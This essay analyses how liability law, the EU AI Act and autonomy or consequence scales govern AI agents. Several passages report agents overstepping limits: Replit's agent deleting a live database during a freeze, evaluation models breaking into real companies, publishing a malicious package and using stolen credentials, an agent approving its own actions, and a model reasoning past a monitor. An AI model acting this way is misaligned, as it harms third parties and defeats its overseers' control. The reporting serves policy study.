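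In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil addresses harms too large for a developer to pay for. He proposes strict liability for abnormally dangerous AI, mandatory insurance, and punitive damages in smaller cases that could have been much worse. Developers would pay these extra damages after a near miss because nobody could collect from them after a catastrophe.

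For example, the €1 billion developer can't pay €99 billion of the €100 billion catastrophe. At annual odds of one in 10,000, that unpaid amount averages €9.9 million a year. If the same flaw also causes a €1 million accident once every ten years, adding €99 million of punitive damages to each accident would make the developer pay the missing €9.9 million a year on average. The €1 million safeguard would then clearly be worth buying.

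A court would have little evidence for the one-in-10,000 chance, which almost entirely determines the award. If the true chance is one in a million, the right addition is €990,000. The US Supreme Court has also held that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation will be constitutional, and this one is 99 times the compensation. With insurance, the estimate would come from a company that loses money if it guesses too low, but insurers have limited assets too.

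The Future of Life Institute (2026), an organisation that campaigns on AI risk, has published a model bill for US states that avoids these estimates. Developers of the most advanced models would be strictly liable for catastrophic harm, and victims wouldn't have to prove negligence, a defect or an absence of human control. A court would still have to decide whether a harm was catastrophic, which brings back a kind of tier, but it could do so after seeing the damage. Unless other rules require insurance, a developer might still be unable to pay for a catastrophe.

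A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI describes lost innovation as the strongest argument against strict liability, but argues that such liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. That is a good answer if developers also receive most of the benefits. When much of the benefit goes to other people, charging a developer for all of the harm could stop a product that does more good than harm. But that is a better reason to subsidise useful products than to leave victims to pay for the harm.

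### When the approver takes the blame

An approval gate can change who is responsible without making the action much safer. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. This person protects the system much as a car's crumple zone protects the passengers in a crash.

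Her concern fits a 2018 accident in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at a phone and pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Prosecutors had decided not to charge Uber, although it had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving. The driver was careless, but Uber had designed a job in which a person had to stay alert for hours while almost nothing happened. Uber settled with the victim's family, so civil liability reached the company even though criminal charges did not.

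The incentives for agent vendors could be similar. Suppose a vendor pays for mistakes that nobody approved, and the customer pays for mistakes that an employee approved. If one in 1,000 payments of €40,000 is fraudulent, adding an approval prompt saves the vendor an average of €40 per payment. If approvers catch 13.6% of bad payments, as in Anthropic's study, the prompt prevents only €5.44 of that loss, and the other €34.56 moves to the customer. The vendor would benefit from adding prompts that almost nobody reads, and would gain nothing by improving them.

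Some approvers should still be held responsible, because they have the time, information and authority to stop a bad payment. A finance director who dismisses a clear warning about a changed account deserves some of the blame, but someone who reviews 200 payments a day and sees only a supplier's name and an amount for each deserves very little. Courts and employers should ask what the approver could see and whether they could realistically have refused. A log that records the contents of the screen can show what was visible.

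The law can also limit how much of the cost companies pass on. The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill would bar a developer from citing human control as a defense. According to its summary, the bill would also void contracts that force others to cover a frontier developer's liability. A separate product liability bill from the institute would let courts consider whether a model's control mechanisms were adequate, and could make several companies in the chain jointly liable. Under such a rule, a vendor that relied on a prompt most people click through would have to defend the prompt as part of its product.

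## How does the EU AI Act decide which agents need human oversight?

The EU AI Act requires human oversight only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. The classification depends mainly on the system's intended purpose, as stated by its provider, which is usually the company that built it. Ranking job applicants is a high-risk use, so an agent that only recommends candidates needs oversight. Paying suppliers and writing software are not high-risk uses, so an agent built for those tasks usually doesn't need oversight under the Act, even if it can delete a company's customer database.

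The oversight rules don't apply yet. The EU postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), partly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### Four tiers

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, describes four levels of risk.

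| Tier | What puts a system there | What follows | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | One of nine banned practices, such as social scoring | Nobody may sell or use it for that practice | February 2025 for eight practices, 2 December 2026 for the ninth |
| High | A safety role in a regulated product, or a listed use | Human oversight, logs and other safeguards | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
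| Limited | Contact with people, or generated content | Disclosure that AI is involved | 2 August 2026, with extra time for some older systems |
| Minimal | Everything else | Very little | No separate date |

The AI Act has no separate risk tier for agents. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission explains that the ordinary rules for AI systems and models apply to them, though it calls its thinking on agents preliminary. The 2026 regulation lists "Agentic AI" among the technologies that outside assessors can be qualified to check, but this listing doesn't make an agent high-risk.

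### Agents inside regulated products

Under Article 6 of the Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an outside assessment of the product. The Commission gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example.

The 2026 amendments narrowed the meaning of "safety component". AI that only adds convenience or efficiency no longer counts as one, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Suppose a hospital's infusion pump contains one agent that adjusts the dose and another that reorders supplies. The dosing agent would count, because a mistake could kill a patient. The reordering agent probably wouldn't, unless running out of a drug would put someone in danger.

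This is the closest the Act comes to a rule based on impact, but it covers only products under the listed laws. The amendments also removed machinery from the Act's direct oversight requirements. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding rules to the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

### The list of high-risk uses

Most software agents aren't part of a regulated product, so their status depends on a list in Annex III of the Act. It covers eight areas:

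- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Only specific uses within these areas count. Assessing a person's creditworthiness is on the list, for example, but assessing a company's isn't.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply the list. They were published on 19 May, after the Act's deadline of 2 February. The consultation closed on 23 July, according to the law firm Arendt. The compliance company Secure Privacy reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026, but none appears to have come out by early December. The final version won't be binding either, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret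 the Act authoritatively.

Under the draft, adding a human approver doesn't change whether a use is on the list of high-risk uses. The European Commission reasons that human involvement can't change what a system is for, and that high-risk systems are required to have oversight, so having it doesn't make them any less high-risk. This is the right approach, and it avoids the error in Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj's score, which put any agent with an approver in the lowest tier.

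The draft also stops providers from avoiding the rules by splitting a system into parts. Suppose one agent extracts facts from CVs, another scores the candidates and a third invites the top ten to interview. The extraction agent might be exempt on its own, but the three together influence who gets a job, so the Commission would treat them as one high-risk system.

It is less clear how far this reaches. One paragraph of the draft could be read as denying exemptions to any AI system that is part of an interconnected agentic system. Another still allows exemptions for procedural or preparatory functions that are genuinely separable and don't feed into decisions about individuals. The final version should settle whether an agent that only books meeting rooms for interviews can be exempt.

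### Four exemptions

A system with a listed use can still avoid high-risk status if it meets at least one of four conditions in Article 6(3). Here is how they might work in hiring:

- **A narrow procedural task.** The system sorts applications into folders by the job applied for. It can't rank them or label them as more or less useful.
- **An improvement to finished human work.** The system makes a recruiter's written decision clearer. It can't change the outcome or anyone's legal or economic position.
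- **A check for unusual decisions.** The system compares completed decisions with earlier ones and points out differences. It can't replace or influence the original decision without a proper human review.
- **A preparatory task.** The system finds the employment laws and company policies that apply. It can't recommend what to do about a particular candidate.

None of these exemptions applies if the system profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their performance, reliability or behaviour. In the draft's example, a system that looks for unusual hiring decisions is high-risk because it also profiles the recruiters by evaluating their personal characteristics, even though it doesn't assess the applicants.

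A system can be exempt only if it meets one of the four conditions. The Commission says there is no separate assessment of whether a system poses a significant risk, so a provider can't get an exemption by showing that its ranking tool could do little harm. A system that meets a condition can be exempt even if some risk remains.

Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify, but they must document their reasoning and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can ask for the documents, reclassify the system, and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. Outsiders in the EU will mostly have to trust the authorities to check a provider's reasoning, whereas Canada's government departments must publish their completed risk assessments.

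### What oversight a high-risk agent needs

Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system safely. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias.

The Act requires oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The field of use largely determines which agents are high-risk, but how much oversight those agents need also depends on their autonomy and the consequences of their actions. A tool that ranks applicants for a national employer should need more oversight than one that ranks four applicants for a weekend job.

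The provider has to work out how much oversight is enough, with little official help so far. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide to the law's timetable that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published.

Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, and it sets no minimum catch rate. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests that range from simple checklists to resource-intensive experiments on how well oversight works. The permission prompts in Anthropic's study might have passed a checklist, because the testers could read each command and refuse it, but the experiment showed that they approved most of the dangerous ones.

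#### Two people for biometric identification

The Act has a much more specific rule for remote biometric identification, which typically means identifying people at a distance by comparing their faces or other features with a database. The rule is a true approval gate because nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each person catches 80% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, together they would catch 96%. They would catch fewer if the same blurry photograph misled them both.

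The rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in these areas can be especially harmful because it could lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry. The Act requires separate authorisation for some police uses, but authorising a search doesn't show that the resulting match is correct.

#### Logs

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use.

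This is a sensible minimum, but it leaves many decisions to the provider, such as whether a hiring agent's log records what the recruiter saw before accepting a recommendation.

#### Systems already on the market

Older systems can avoid these duties for years. If a provider lawfully sells a hiring agent before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules won't apply to it unless its design later changes significantly. The provider can also keep selling the same type and model after that date under the same exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

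This exception suits a machine that stays the same for a decade better than an agent whose provider replaces the underlying model every few months. A new model could change how the agent ranks people without changing its interface or stated purpose. The agent may require human oversight only if that counts as a significant change in design.

### Classifying four agents

A provider can classify an agent by answering these questions in order:

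1. Does it do anything the Act bans?
2. Is it a regulated product that needs an outside assessment, or a safety component of one?
3. Does its intended purpose include a use in Annex III?
4. If so, does one of the four exemptions apply, and does it avoid profiling people?

Assume that the answer to the first two questions is no for all four agents below.

#### A CV-ranking tool that only recommends

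CV-sorting software is high-risk under the Act, even if a recruiter makes the final decision. Recruitment is a listed use, and the Commission gives this software as an example. The exemptions for narrow procedural tasks and preparatory tasks don't apply, because the software ranks applicants and recommends specific candidates. It also profiles applicants by using their personal data to predict how well they would do the job.

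The result would be the same for a café owner who uses the tool to rank four applicants and then interviews all of them. The ranking could still bias the owner, but the likely harm is small.

#### The accounts-payable agent

Paying invoices isn't a listed use. The agent doesn't assess anyone's creditworthiness, and most of its suppliers are companies. So the agent isn't high-risk, whether it pays €29 or €40,000, and giving it permission to delete the supplier records wouldn't change that.

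The draft counts a freelance supplier as a natural person, but that alone doesn't make paying one a listed use. If the agent withheld a freelancer's payment, Article 22 of the GDPR might apply even though the AI Act's oversight rules didn't.

If the vendor added a feature that reads employees' expense claims and scores each employee's trustworthiness, the agent would probably be high-risk, because its purpose would include evaluating workers. The oversight rules would then apply because of a feature that moves no money, although a €40,000 payment did not trigger them.

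#### A coding agent that can delete a production database

Software development isn't a listed use either, so this agent isn't high-risk. The deletion could be permanent and stop the company from operating, but deleting live databases isn't a coding agent's intended purpose. The Act's concept of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" doesn't change the classification, because it affects how people oversee a high-risk system, not whether an ordinary coding agent counts as one.

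The answer could change if a provider sold the agent as a safety component for an electricity network, which is a listed use. An ordinary coding agent used by an electricity company probably wouldn't qualify, even if the network relied on the database the agent deleted.

#### A general assistant marketed for any task

If a provider presents an assistant as suitable for any task and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the draft treats those uses as part of its intended purpose. The assistant is then high-risk, particularly if it could feasibly do those tasks and people could be expected to use it that way. The exemptions wouldn't apply, because "any task" includes profiling people.

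A provider can avoid this by clearly excluding the listed uses in its instructions, contracts and advertising. One line in the terms of service won't be enough if the provider's website shows the assistant choosing job candidates.

If a customer uses the assistant to rank applicants anyway, the customer may take on the provider's duties because it changed the system's intended purpose. The original provider would normally have to help with documentation and technical access, but the 2026 amendments exempt it if it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. The customer could therefore be responsible for a system that it didn't build and can't fully inspect.

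| Agent | Listed use? | High-risk? | A serious mistake it could make |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV-ranking tool | Yes | Yes | A good applicant loses a job |
| Accounts-payable agent | No | No | €40,000 goes to a fraudster |
| Coding agent | No | No | A company permanently loses its main database |
| General assistant | Yes, unless the provider consistently excludes such uses | Yes, on the same condition | Depends on the tools it can use |

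Two versions of the general assistant could have the same model, tools and bank access but be in different tiers because their sales material differs.

### The case for classifying by use

The Act accounts for consequences by category of use, not for each action. Annex III lists uses that EU lawmakers considered a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. When the Commission considers adding a use, Article 7 requires it to take into account how severe the harm could be, how many people it could affect, how autonomously the system acts and how easily the outcome can be corrected.

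This gives companies more certainty before they sell anything. A vendor knows whether it is selling a hiring tool, but it may not know which databases a customer will connect or whether the customer keeps backups. A law that required the vendor to predict the worst action of every customer's agent would be much harder to follow and enforce.

The list also protects people who can't easily protect themselves. A rejected applicant didn't choose the ranking tool and may never learn that it made a mistake. A company that could lose its own database has a strong reason to keep a backup, even if the law doesn't require one. This difference is probably the best argument for including the CV tool and leaving out the accounts-payable agent. The argument is weaker when the database holds a clinic's appointments or a bank's customer accounts, because losing it would also harm people outside the company.

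Separate rules for general-purpose models fill part of the gap. A model's autonomy and use of tools can determine whether the Commission designates it as posing systemic risk. If it does, the developer must manage the model's risks, including those from agentic use. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

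These rules could make a coding agent less likely to delete a database by mistake. They don't ensure that anyone approves the deletion, because they apply to the model's developer, while the company using the agent usually decides what it can access.

### Where intended purpose falls short

An agent's intended purpose is the job it is meant to do, but many of the worst mistakes come from how it tries to do that job. In Anthropic's billing example, the purpose was harmless, but the agent chose a role with full control of the account. A provider could describe its agent's purpose accurately without revealing this risk.

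The agent's purpose is also set before it is sold, but its powers can change every day. A company might install a coding agent that can only read a test database, then let it change the live database a month later. A mistake could then do far more damage, but the agent's tier stays the same because it is still for coding. Similarly, a CV-ranking agent stays in the high-risk tier even if the company removes every tool except the ability to display a list.

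The inventory that Nannini and colleagues recommend in "AI Agents Under EU Law" would reveal a coding agent's permission to delete a live database, which a description of the agent's purpose could leave out. Finding that permission helps a company manage the danger, but under the current Act it doesn't make the agent high-risk or create a legal duty to have a person oversee the agent.

Nannini and colleagues also conclude that high-risk agents can't currently meet the Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. The Act could therefore be too demanding for some hiring agents while requiring no human oversight of a coding agent whose permissions let it do far more damage. A provider can reduce untraceable drift by limiting the agent to a fixed set of tools and testing each update, though the agent then loses some of the flexibility that makes it useful.

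In "Regulating AI Agents", Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue more broadly that the Act was designed for conventional AI systems, and that its reliance on industry self-regulation and its division of enforcement responsibilities are poorly suited to agents. The general assistant is an example, because its provider decides which uses to exclude but the customer decides how to use it.

The draft guidelines address some of these problems by treating linked agents as one system and not letting providers rely on a token disclaimer, but they can't add coding or bookkeeping to the list. The Commission can add new uses by itself, but only within the eight existing areas and if the risk to health, safety or fundamental rights is at least as great as for the uses already listed. A general rule for agents that can delete databases or make large payments would almost certainly need new legislation.

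## Do rules based on consequence capture agent risk better than rules based on autonomy?

Consequence is a better basis than autonomy for deciding which actions need a person's approval, since an agent can act just as independently when it pays €29 as when it pays €40,000. But a rule based on consequences works only if somebody knows what an action could affect. In 2026, AI models broke into real organisations' systems during tests that Anthropic believed were cut off from the internet. A rule based on autonomy would have required close monitoring of those tests even if everyone believed they were isolated.

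### Three scales of autonomy

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt the six levels of driving automation to AI agents in general:

| Level | What the AI system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| A.0: none | Acts only as the person dictates | Directs everything |
| A.1: restricted | Automates a single task | Directly oversees the other tasks |
| A.2: partial | Automates a range of tasks | Stays engaged, ready to take over at any time |
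| A.3: intermediate | Does most tasks independently | Gives input on critical decisions |
| A.4: high | Does every task independently in certain circumstances | Oversees it when those circumstances don't hold |
| A.5: full | Does every task | Has no oversight or control |

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the user's role. For an agent that handles invoices, they might look like this:

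| Level | User's role | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user does the bookkeeping and asks the agent to find an invoice |
| L2 | Collaborator | The user and the agent divide the invoices, and the user can take over the agent's share |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, but asks which suppliers matter most |
| L4 | Approver | The agent stops only when it is stuck or needs a signature for a consequential action |
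| L5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can only read the log or switch it off |

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every step, or let a weak one work alone on a simple task.

Feng and colleagues' fourth level of autonomy (L4) already contains a consequence rule, because the agent has to identify which actions are consequential enough to need approval. An agent that asks about five payments a month and one that asks about 500 could both be at L4. They acknowledge that reliably identifying consequential actions may be difficult, and they leave the question open.

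*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) provides a third scale, which ranks agents by how much of the program the AI model controls. The scale runs from models whose output has no effect on what the program does next to models that write and run new code. By that description, an ordinary coding agent could count as fully autonomous even if a person approves its commands. Yet *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium that compares several scales, reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. A law that restricted "fully autonomous" agents would therefore have to define the term, and the definition could determine whether the law covered any products already on sale.

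### The case for limiting autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues argue that risk grows as users give up control. A user may notice a chatbot's mistake before acting on it, but an agent's mistake may lead it to choose the wrong tool, which can cause further mistakes in a long task. An agent that can run any code might also override the controls meant to stop it. They would therefore avoid agents that can write and run code beyond preset constraints and prefer semi-autonomous ones that leave people some control.

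The point about overriding controls is good. In testing with its protections off, Magentic-UI's agent overrode controls by approving its own actions.

The broader claim that risk rises with autonomy has weaker support. Mitchell and colleagues collected statements about agents from research, industry surveys, case studies and news reports, and sorted them by the values at stake, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. This is a sensible way to find risks, but it doesn't measure how quickly risk rises with autonomy, or whether autonomy adds more risk than access to a bank account.

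A rule based on autonomy is also easier to apply to an agent that writes its own code. Such an agent can take actions nobody has listed, so a company can't rate them all in advance, but the company can still check whether the software waits for a person. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, by Stein, Cihon and colleagues, proposes scoring agents from the code that connects the model to its tools. This is cheaper and less risky than watching the agent at work, because nobody has to run it. However, the method scores both impact and oversight, so half of its measure of autonomy is already about consequence.

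The code also can't show how people will use the agent. Anthropic describes autonomy as something the model, the user and the product create together. In early 2026, when Claude Code still asked for approval by default, new users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The same software could therefore be close to L4 for one user and close to L5 for another.

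The experienced users were still paying attention, though. They interrupted Claude in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) They may have been watching more closely or doing harder work that needed more correction.

#### Certificates for autonomy

Feng and colleagues suggest that an independent body could certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent operates. The certificate would apply to a particular model, set of tools and environment, so a developer who added a database-editing tool would have to renew it. In this respect, the proposal is better than the EU AI Act, under which a coding agent stays in the same tier when it gains access to a live database.

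The proposed test for autonomy certificates is less convincing. The evaluator first runs the agent with no help. If the agent doesn't complete enough tasks, the evaluator adds approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until it completes enough. The agent's autonomy level depends on how much help it needed. But a reckless agent that never asks for anything and keeps failing would need a lot of help, so it could get a low level. A certificate should also depend on whether the agent ever acts when it is supposed to wait.

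### The case for consequence

Feng and colleagues point out that an agent whose only tool is a calculator could do little damage even if it ran unsupervised in the background all day. They also think L5 agents may be justifiable in a closed environment where their actions can't affect the outside world. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel are stricter, and consider full autonomy undesirable unless the agent's effects are wholly contained, its capabilities are significantly limited and it is robustly aligned, meaning that it reliably does what people intend. In both accounts, whether autonomy is acceptable depends largely on what the agent could do with it.

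Low autonomy doesn't make a dangerous action safe. A script that empties a database every night makes no decisions, so it would be at A.0 for autonomy, but it will delete the wrong data if somebody types the wrong database name. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that agents may need minimal oversight if they only carry out predefined workflows. That is reasonable for an agent that sends reminders but not for one that deletes records.

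Requiring approval may also change an agent's autonomy level without changing its risk much. Feng and colleagues imagine one agent that can earn money by itself and another that needs a user's simple approval to do so, and they conclude that the two pose similar risks. Likewise, an agent that can send €40,000 after one careless click poses a similar risk to one that can send it without approval.

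### Likelihood and size

Both arguments are partly right because autonomy mainly affects how likely harm is, while consequence is how large that harm would be. Singapore's framework separates its risk factors in roughly this way. A rule based on only one of the two can rank agents' risks in the wrong order.

Suppose one agent files invoices without supervision. It misfiles one in 20, and each mistake costs €1 to fix, so the average loss is five cents per invoice. Another agent makes €40,000 payments, and a person must approve each one. One in 1,000 is fraudulent and the approver catches 90% of those, so the average loss is €4 per payment. A rule based on autonomy would put more oversight on the filing agent, although the payment agent loses 80 times as much per action. The approver would have to catch 99.875% of the fraudulent payments to make the two average losses equal.

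A rule based only on consequence fails in a different case, when agents can cause the same harm but differ in how often they cause it. Suppose two agents can both make €40,000 payments. One follows a fixed procedure and pays the wrong party once in 10,000 payments, while the other chooses its own steps and does so once in 100. Their average losses are €4 and €400 per payment, but the rule would treat them the same.

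Autonomy can also affect how much harm an agent does. If a faulty setting sends every small payment to the wrong account, a person who properly checks each payment will stop the first one. If nobody checks for two weeks, about 350 payments go out, totalling €10,150. So a company that rates consequences one action at a time should also ask how long the agent will run before anyone checks.

### Autonomy and risk in real use

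Anthropic's February 2026 analysis is useful here because it scored the same actions for both autonomy and risk. It took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from customers who build on its models. Claude rated each call from 1 to 10 for how much harm a mistake could do and how independently the agent seemed to be acting. Anthropic then grouped similar actions and averaged their scores. Here are some of the groups it published:

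| What the agents were doing | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding code that leaks access keys in an ordinary-looking feature | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Releasing fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
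| Checking that a system is working | 1.1 | 8.0 |

A rule based on autonomy would supervise the system checks more closely than the chemicals. A group can clearly score high on risk and low on autonomy, or the reverse, but Anthropic chose these groups from the extremes, so they don't show how closely risk and autonomy are related overall. Across all the groups, Anthropic found few that scored high on both.

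Some of the scores are also questionable. A risk of 2.2 seems low for trading cryptocurrency, since a bad trade can lose a lot of money. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real, and it suspects that many of the apparent leaks were tests. Claude assigned the scores, and the AURA-Eval results suggest that models are poor at noticing some kinds of danger.

Only 0.8% of the million calls appeared irreversible, so a rule that required approval for irreversible actions would stop an agent about once in every 125 calls. Many companies could manage that, although reversibility alone is a poor guide to harm. Anthropic also couldn't connect calls from the same job, so the figure leaves out harm that builds up across them.

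About 80% of calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. The second figure is probably too high, because Anthropic checked Claude's ratings by hand and found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. But customers may also have had people review the work later, out of Anthropic's view.

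People were involved in some way in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Complex jobs also give an agent more chances to go wrong, which is a reason to supervise them in some other way.

Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action an agent takes. Anthropic sells agents, so it benefits from that conclusion, but its data does support the conclusion, since most of the million calls in the data were low-risk.

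### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted Jason Lemkin's live database after he had declared a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any changes to live systems. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and that the agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval.

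A rule based on autonomy would probably have rated this agent too low. Its instructions required it to wait for a person, which put it at L4 or below, but it acted alone during a freeze. A rule that relied on those instructions would have required little extra oversight. A rule that required testing whether the agent obeyed a freeze might have exposed the problem, as long as the test resembled what happened to Lemkin.

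A consequence rule would have put deleting a live database in a strict tier, where the action is either banned or needs human approval. Lemkin would almost certainly have refused to approve the deletion during a freeze. But the rule would have worked only if software outside the model enforced it, because the agent had already ignored one instruction to wait and could have ignored another.

Even the consequence rule could have failed. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that an agent "in development" had deleted data from the live production database. A company that assumed its agent was working only with development data might have put all the agent's deletions in a lenient tier.

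In response, Replit began automatically separating development databases from live ones. According to Tom's Hardware, Masad said the separation was meant to "prevent this categorically". Replit also improved its rollback system and began work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. The first two changes limit the damage an agent can do, and only the planning mode limits its autonomy. Separating the databases seems the most valuable change, because it doesn't depend on the agent obeying or on anyone reading a prompt.

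### The tests that reached real systems

The 2026 cybersecurity tests are a harder case for consequence rules. Anthropic was measuring how well its models could hack, in exercises where they had to break into a fictional company's computer and find hidden information. It told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three incidents in July, and Anthropic found a fourth in August:

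- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. In four runs, it extracted passwords and other credentials, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used stolen credentials to go further into that company's systems.
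- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January after it was unable to abort its task.

#### What each rule would have required

A rule based on consequences in the supposed environment would have put these tests in a low tier, because a break-in at a fictional company harms nobody. In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy matrix, for example, an agent that makes substantial and lasting changes scores E.2 in a simulated environment and E.4 in a physical one. Anthropic acknowledged afterwards that a test range with only fictional scenarios "may appear to be low-risk".

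A rule based on autonomy would have done better. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work with no human turns, whereas the median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds. Agents that work alone for that many hours would be at or near the top of any of these scales, so they would get the closest monitoring whatever environment they were supposed to be in.

This advantage disappears if the rule makes an exception for sealed environments. Feng and colleagues' allowance for L5 agents in a sandbox could have permitted these tests, because everyone involved believed the tests were running in one. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's exception shouldn't have applied, because it also requires limited capabilities, and Anthropic was running models without their usual cyber safeguards to find out how capable they were.

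A better consequence rule would set the tier by what the agent could do if the test's isolation from the internet failed. A skilled hacking agent could do a great deal, so its tests would start in a high tier. They could move to a lower one only after software had tried and failed to reach the internet from inside the test, and the software would have to keep checking during the run. Anthropic says that validating every internet path beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

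#### Why the agent can't settle the question

An agent may not be a reliable judge of whether its environment is real. In July, Anthropic largely accepted the models' stated belief that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that judgment in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which found that the models tended to interpret evidence in ways that let them continue.

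Anthropic tested this by rerunning Mythos 5 from points in the original record with different evidence. When the environment looked more real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions didn't meaningfully change. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 given the same evidence without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

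The research model's decision to stop may also have been luck, because it continued the attack in most reruns. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models always said first, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the 30% may not carry over to real systems.

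Mistaken reasoning can also mislead automated checks. One type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after a run, would have caught two of the three incidents that Anthropic analysed in depth. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's explanation that nothing was real. The classifiers in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three incidents, and the cyber safeguards on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three. Anthropic ran these comparisons on its own products and has agreed to give METR, an independent evaluation organisation, wide access for a separate investigation.

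A consequence rule also needs a way to block actions, even when the facts about the environment are right. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contrasts these incidents with a test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The access was known in that test, but the model still took unauthorised actions.

| Incident | Autonomy-keyed rule | Consequence rule | Could it have prevented the harm? |
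|---|---|---|---|
| Replit deletion | Little extra oversight, because the agent was supposed to wait for approval | A ban or approval gate for deleting live data | The consequence rule could, if software enforced it |
| Tests with accidental internet access | Close monitoring, unless sealed tests are exempt | Little oversight if rated as a simulation, a lot if rated by what happens when the seal fails | Close monitoring could, if it was live and able to stop the run |
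| UK test with deliberate internet access | Close monitoring | Strict limits on actions against outsiders | Either could, if software blocked the actions in time |

### Scores that combine the two

Some researchers combine autonomy and impact in one assessment because harm depends on both likelihood and size. This is a good idea in principle, but two recent attempts show that how well it works depends heavily on the details.

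#### Multiplying impact by autonomy

The score that Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj propose for agents at financial institutions multiplies impact (*I*) by autonomy (*A*) and adds a smaller term for tools (*T*). One of their examples is an agent that executes trades, with *I* = 10, *A* = 5 and *T* = 13:

*R* = 0.6 × (*I* × *A*) + 0.4 × *T* = 0.6 × (10 × 5) + 0.4 × 13 = 35.2

The strictest tier begins at 28.5, so the agent gets the most demanding tests. That seems right for an agent that can trade without anyone reviewing individual actions.

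The formula has problems when a person oversees the agent. If someone reads a summary of the agent's actions once a day, *A* falls to 3 and the score to 23.2, which puts the agent in the middle tier even though a daily review can't reverse the previous day's trades. If a person must approve every trade, *A* falls to 1 and the score to 11.2, which puts the agent in the lowest tier, as the formula does for any agent with an approver.

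Going from *A* = 5 to *A* = 1 divides the main part of the score by five. If that part is meant to track expected harm, approval would need a catch rate of 80% to justify this reduction. With the 13.6% catch rate from Anthropic's study of coding sessions, *A* should fall only from 5 to 4.32, which would give a score of about 31.1, still in the strictest tier.

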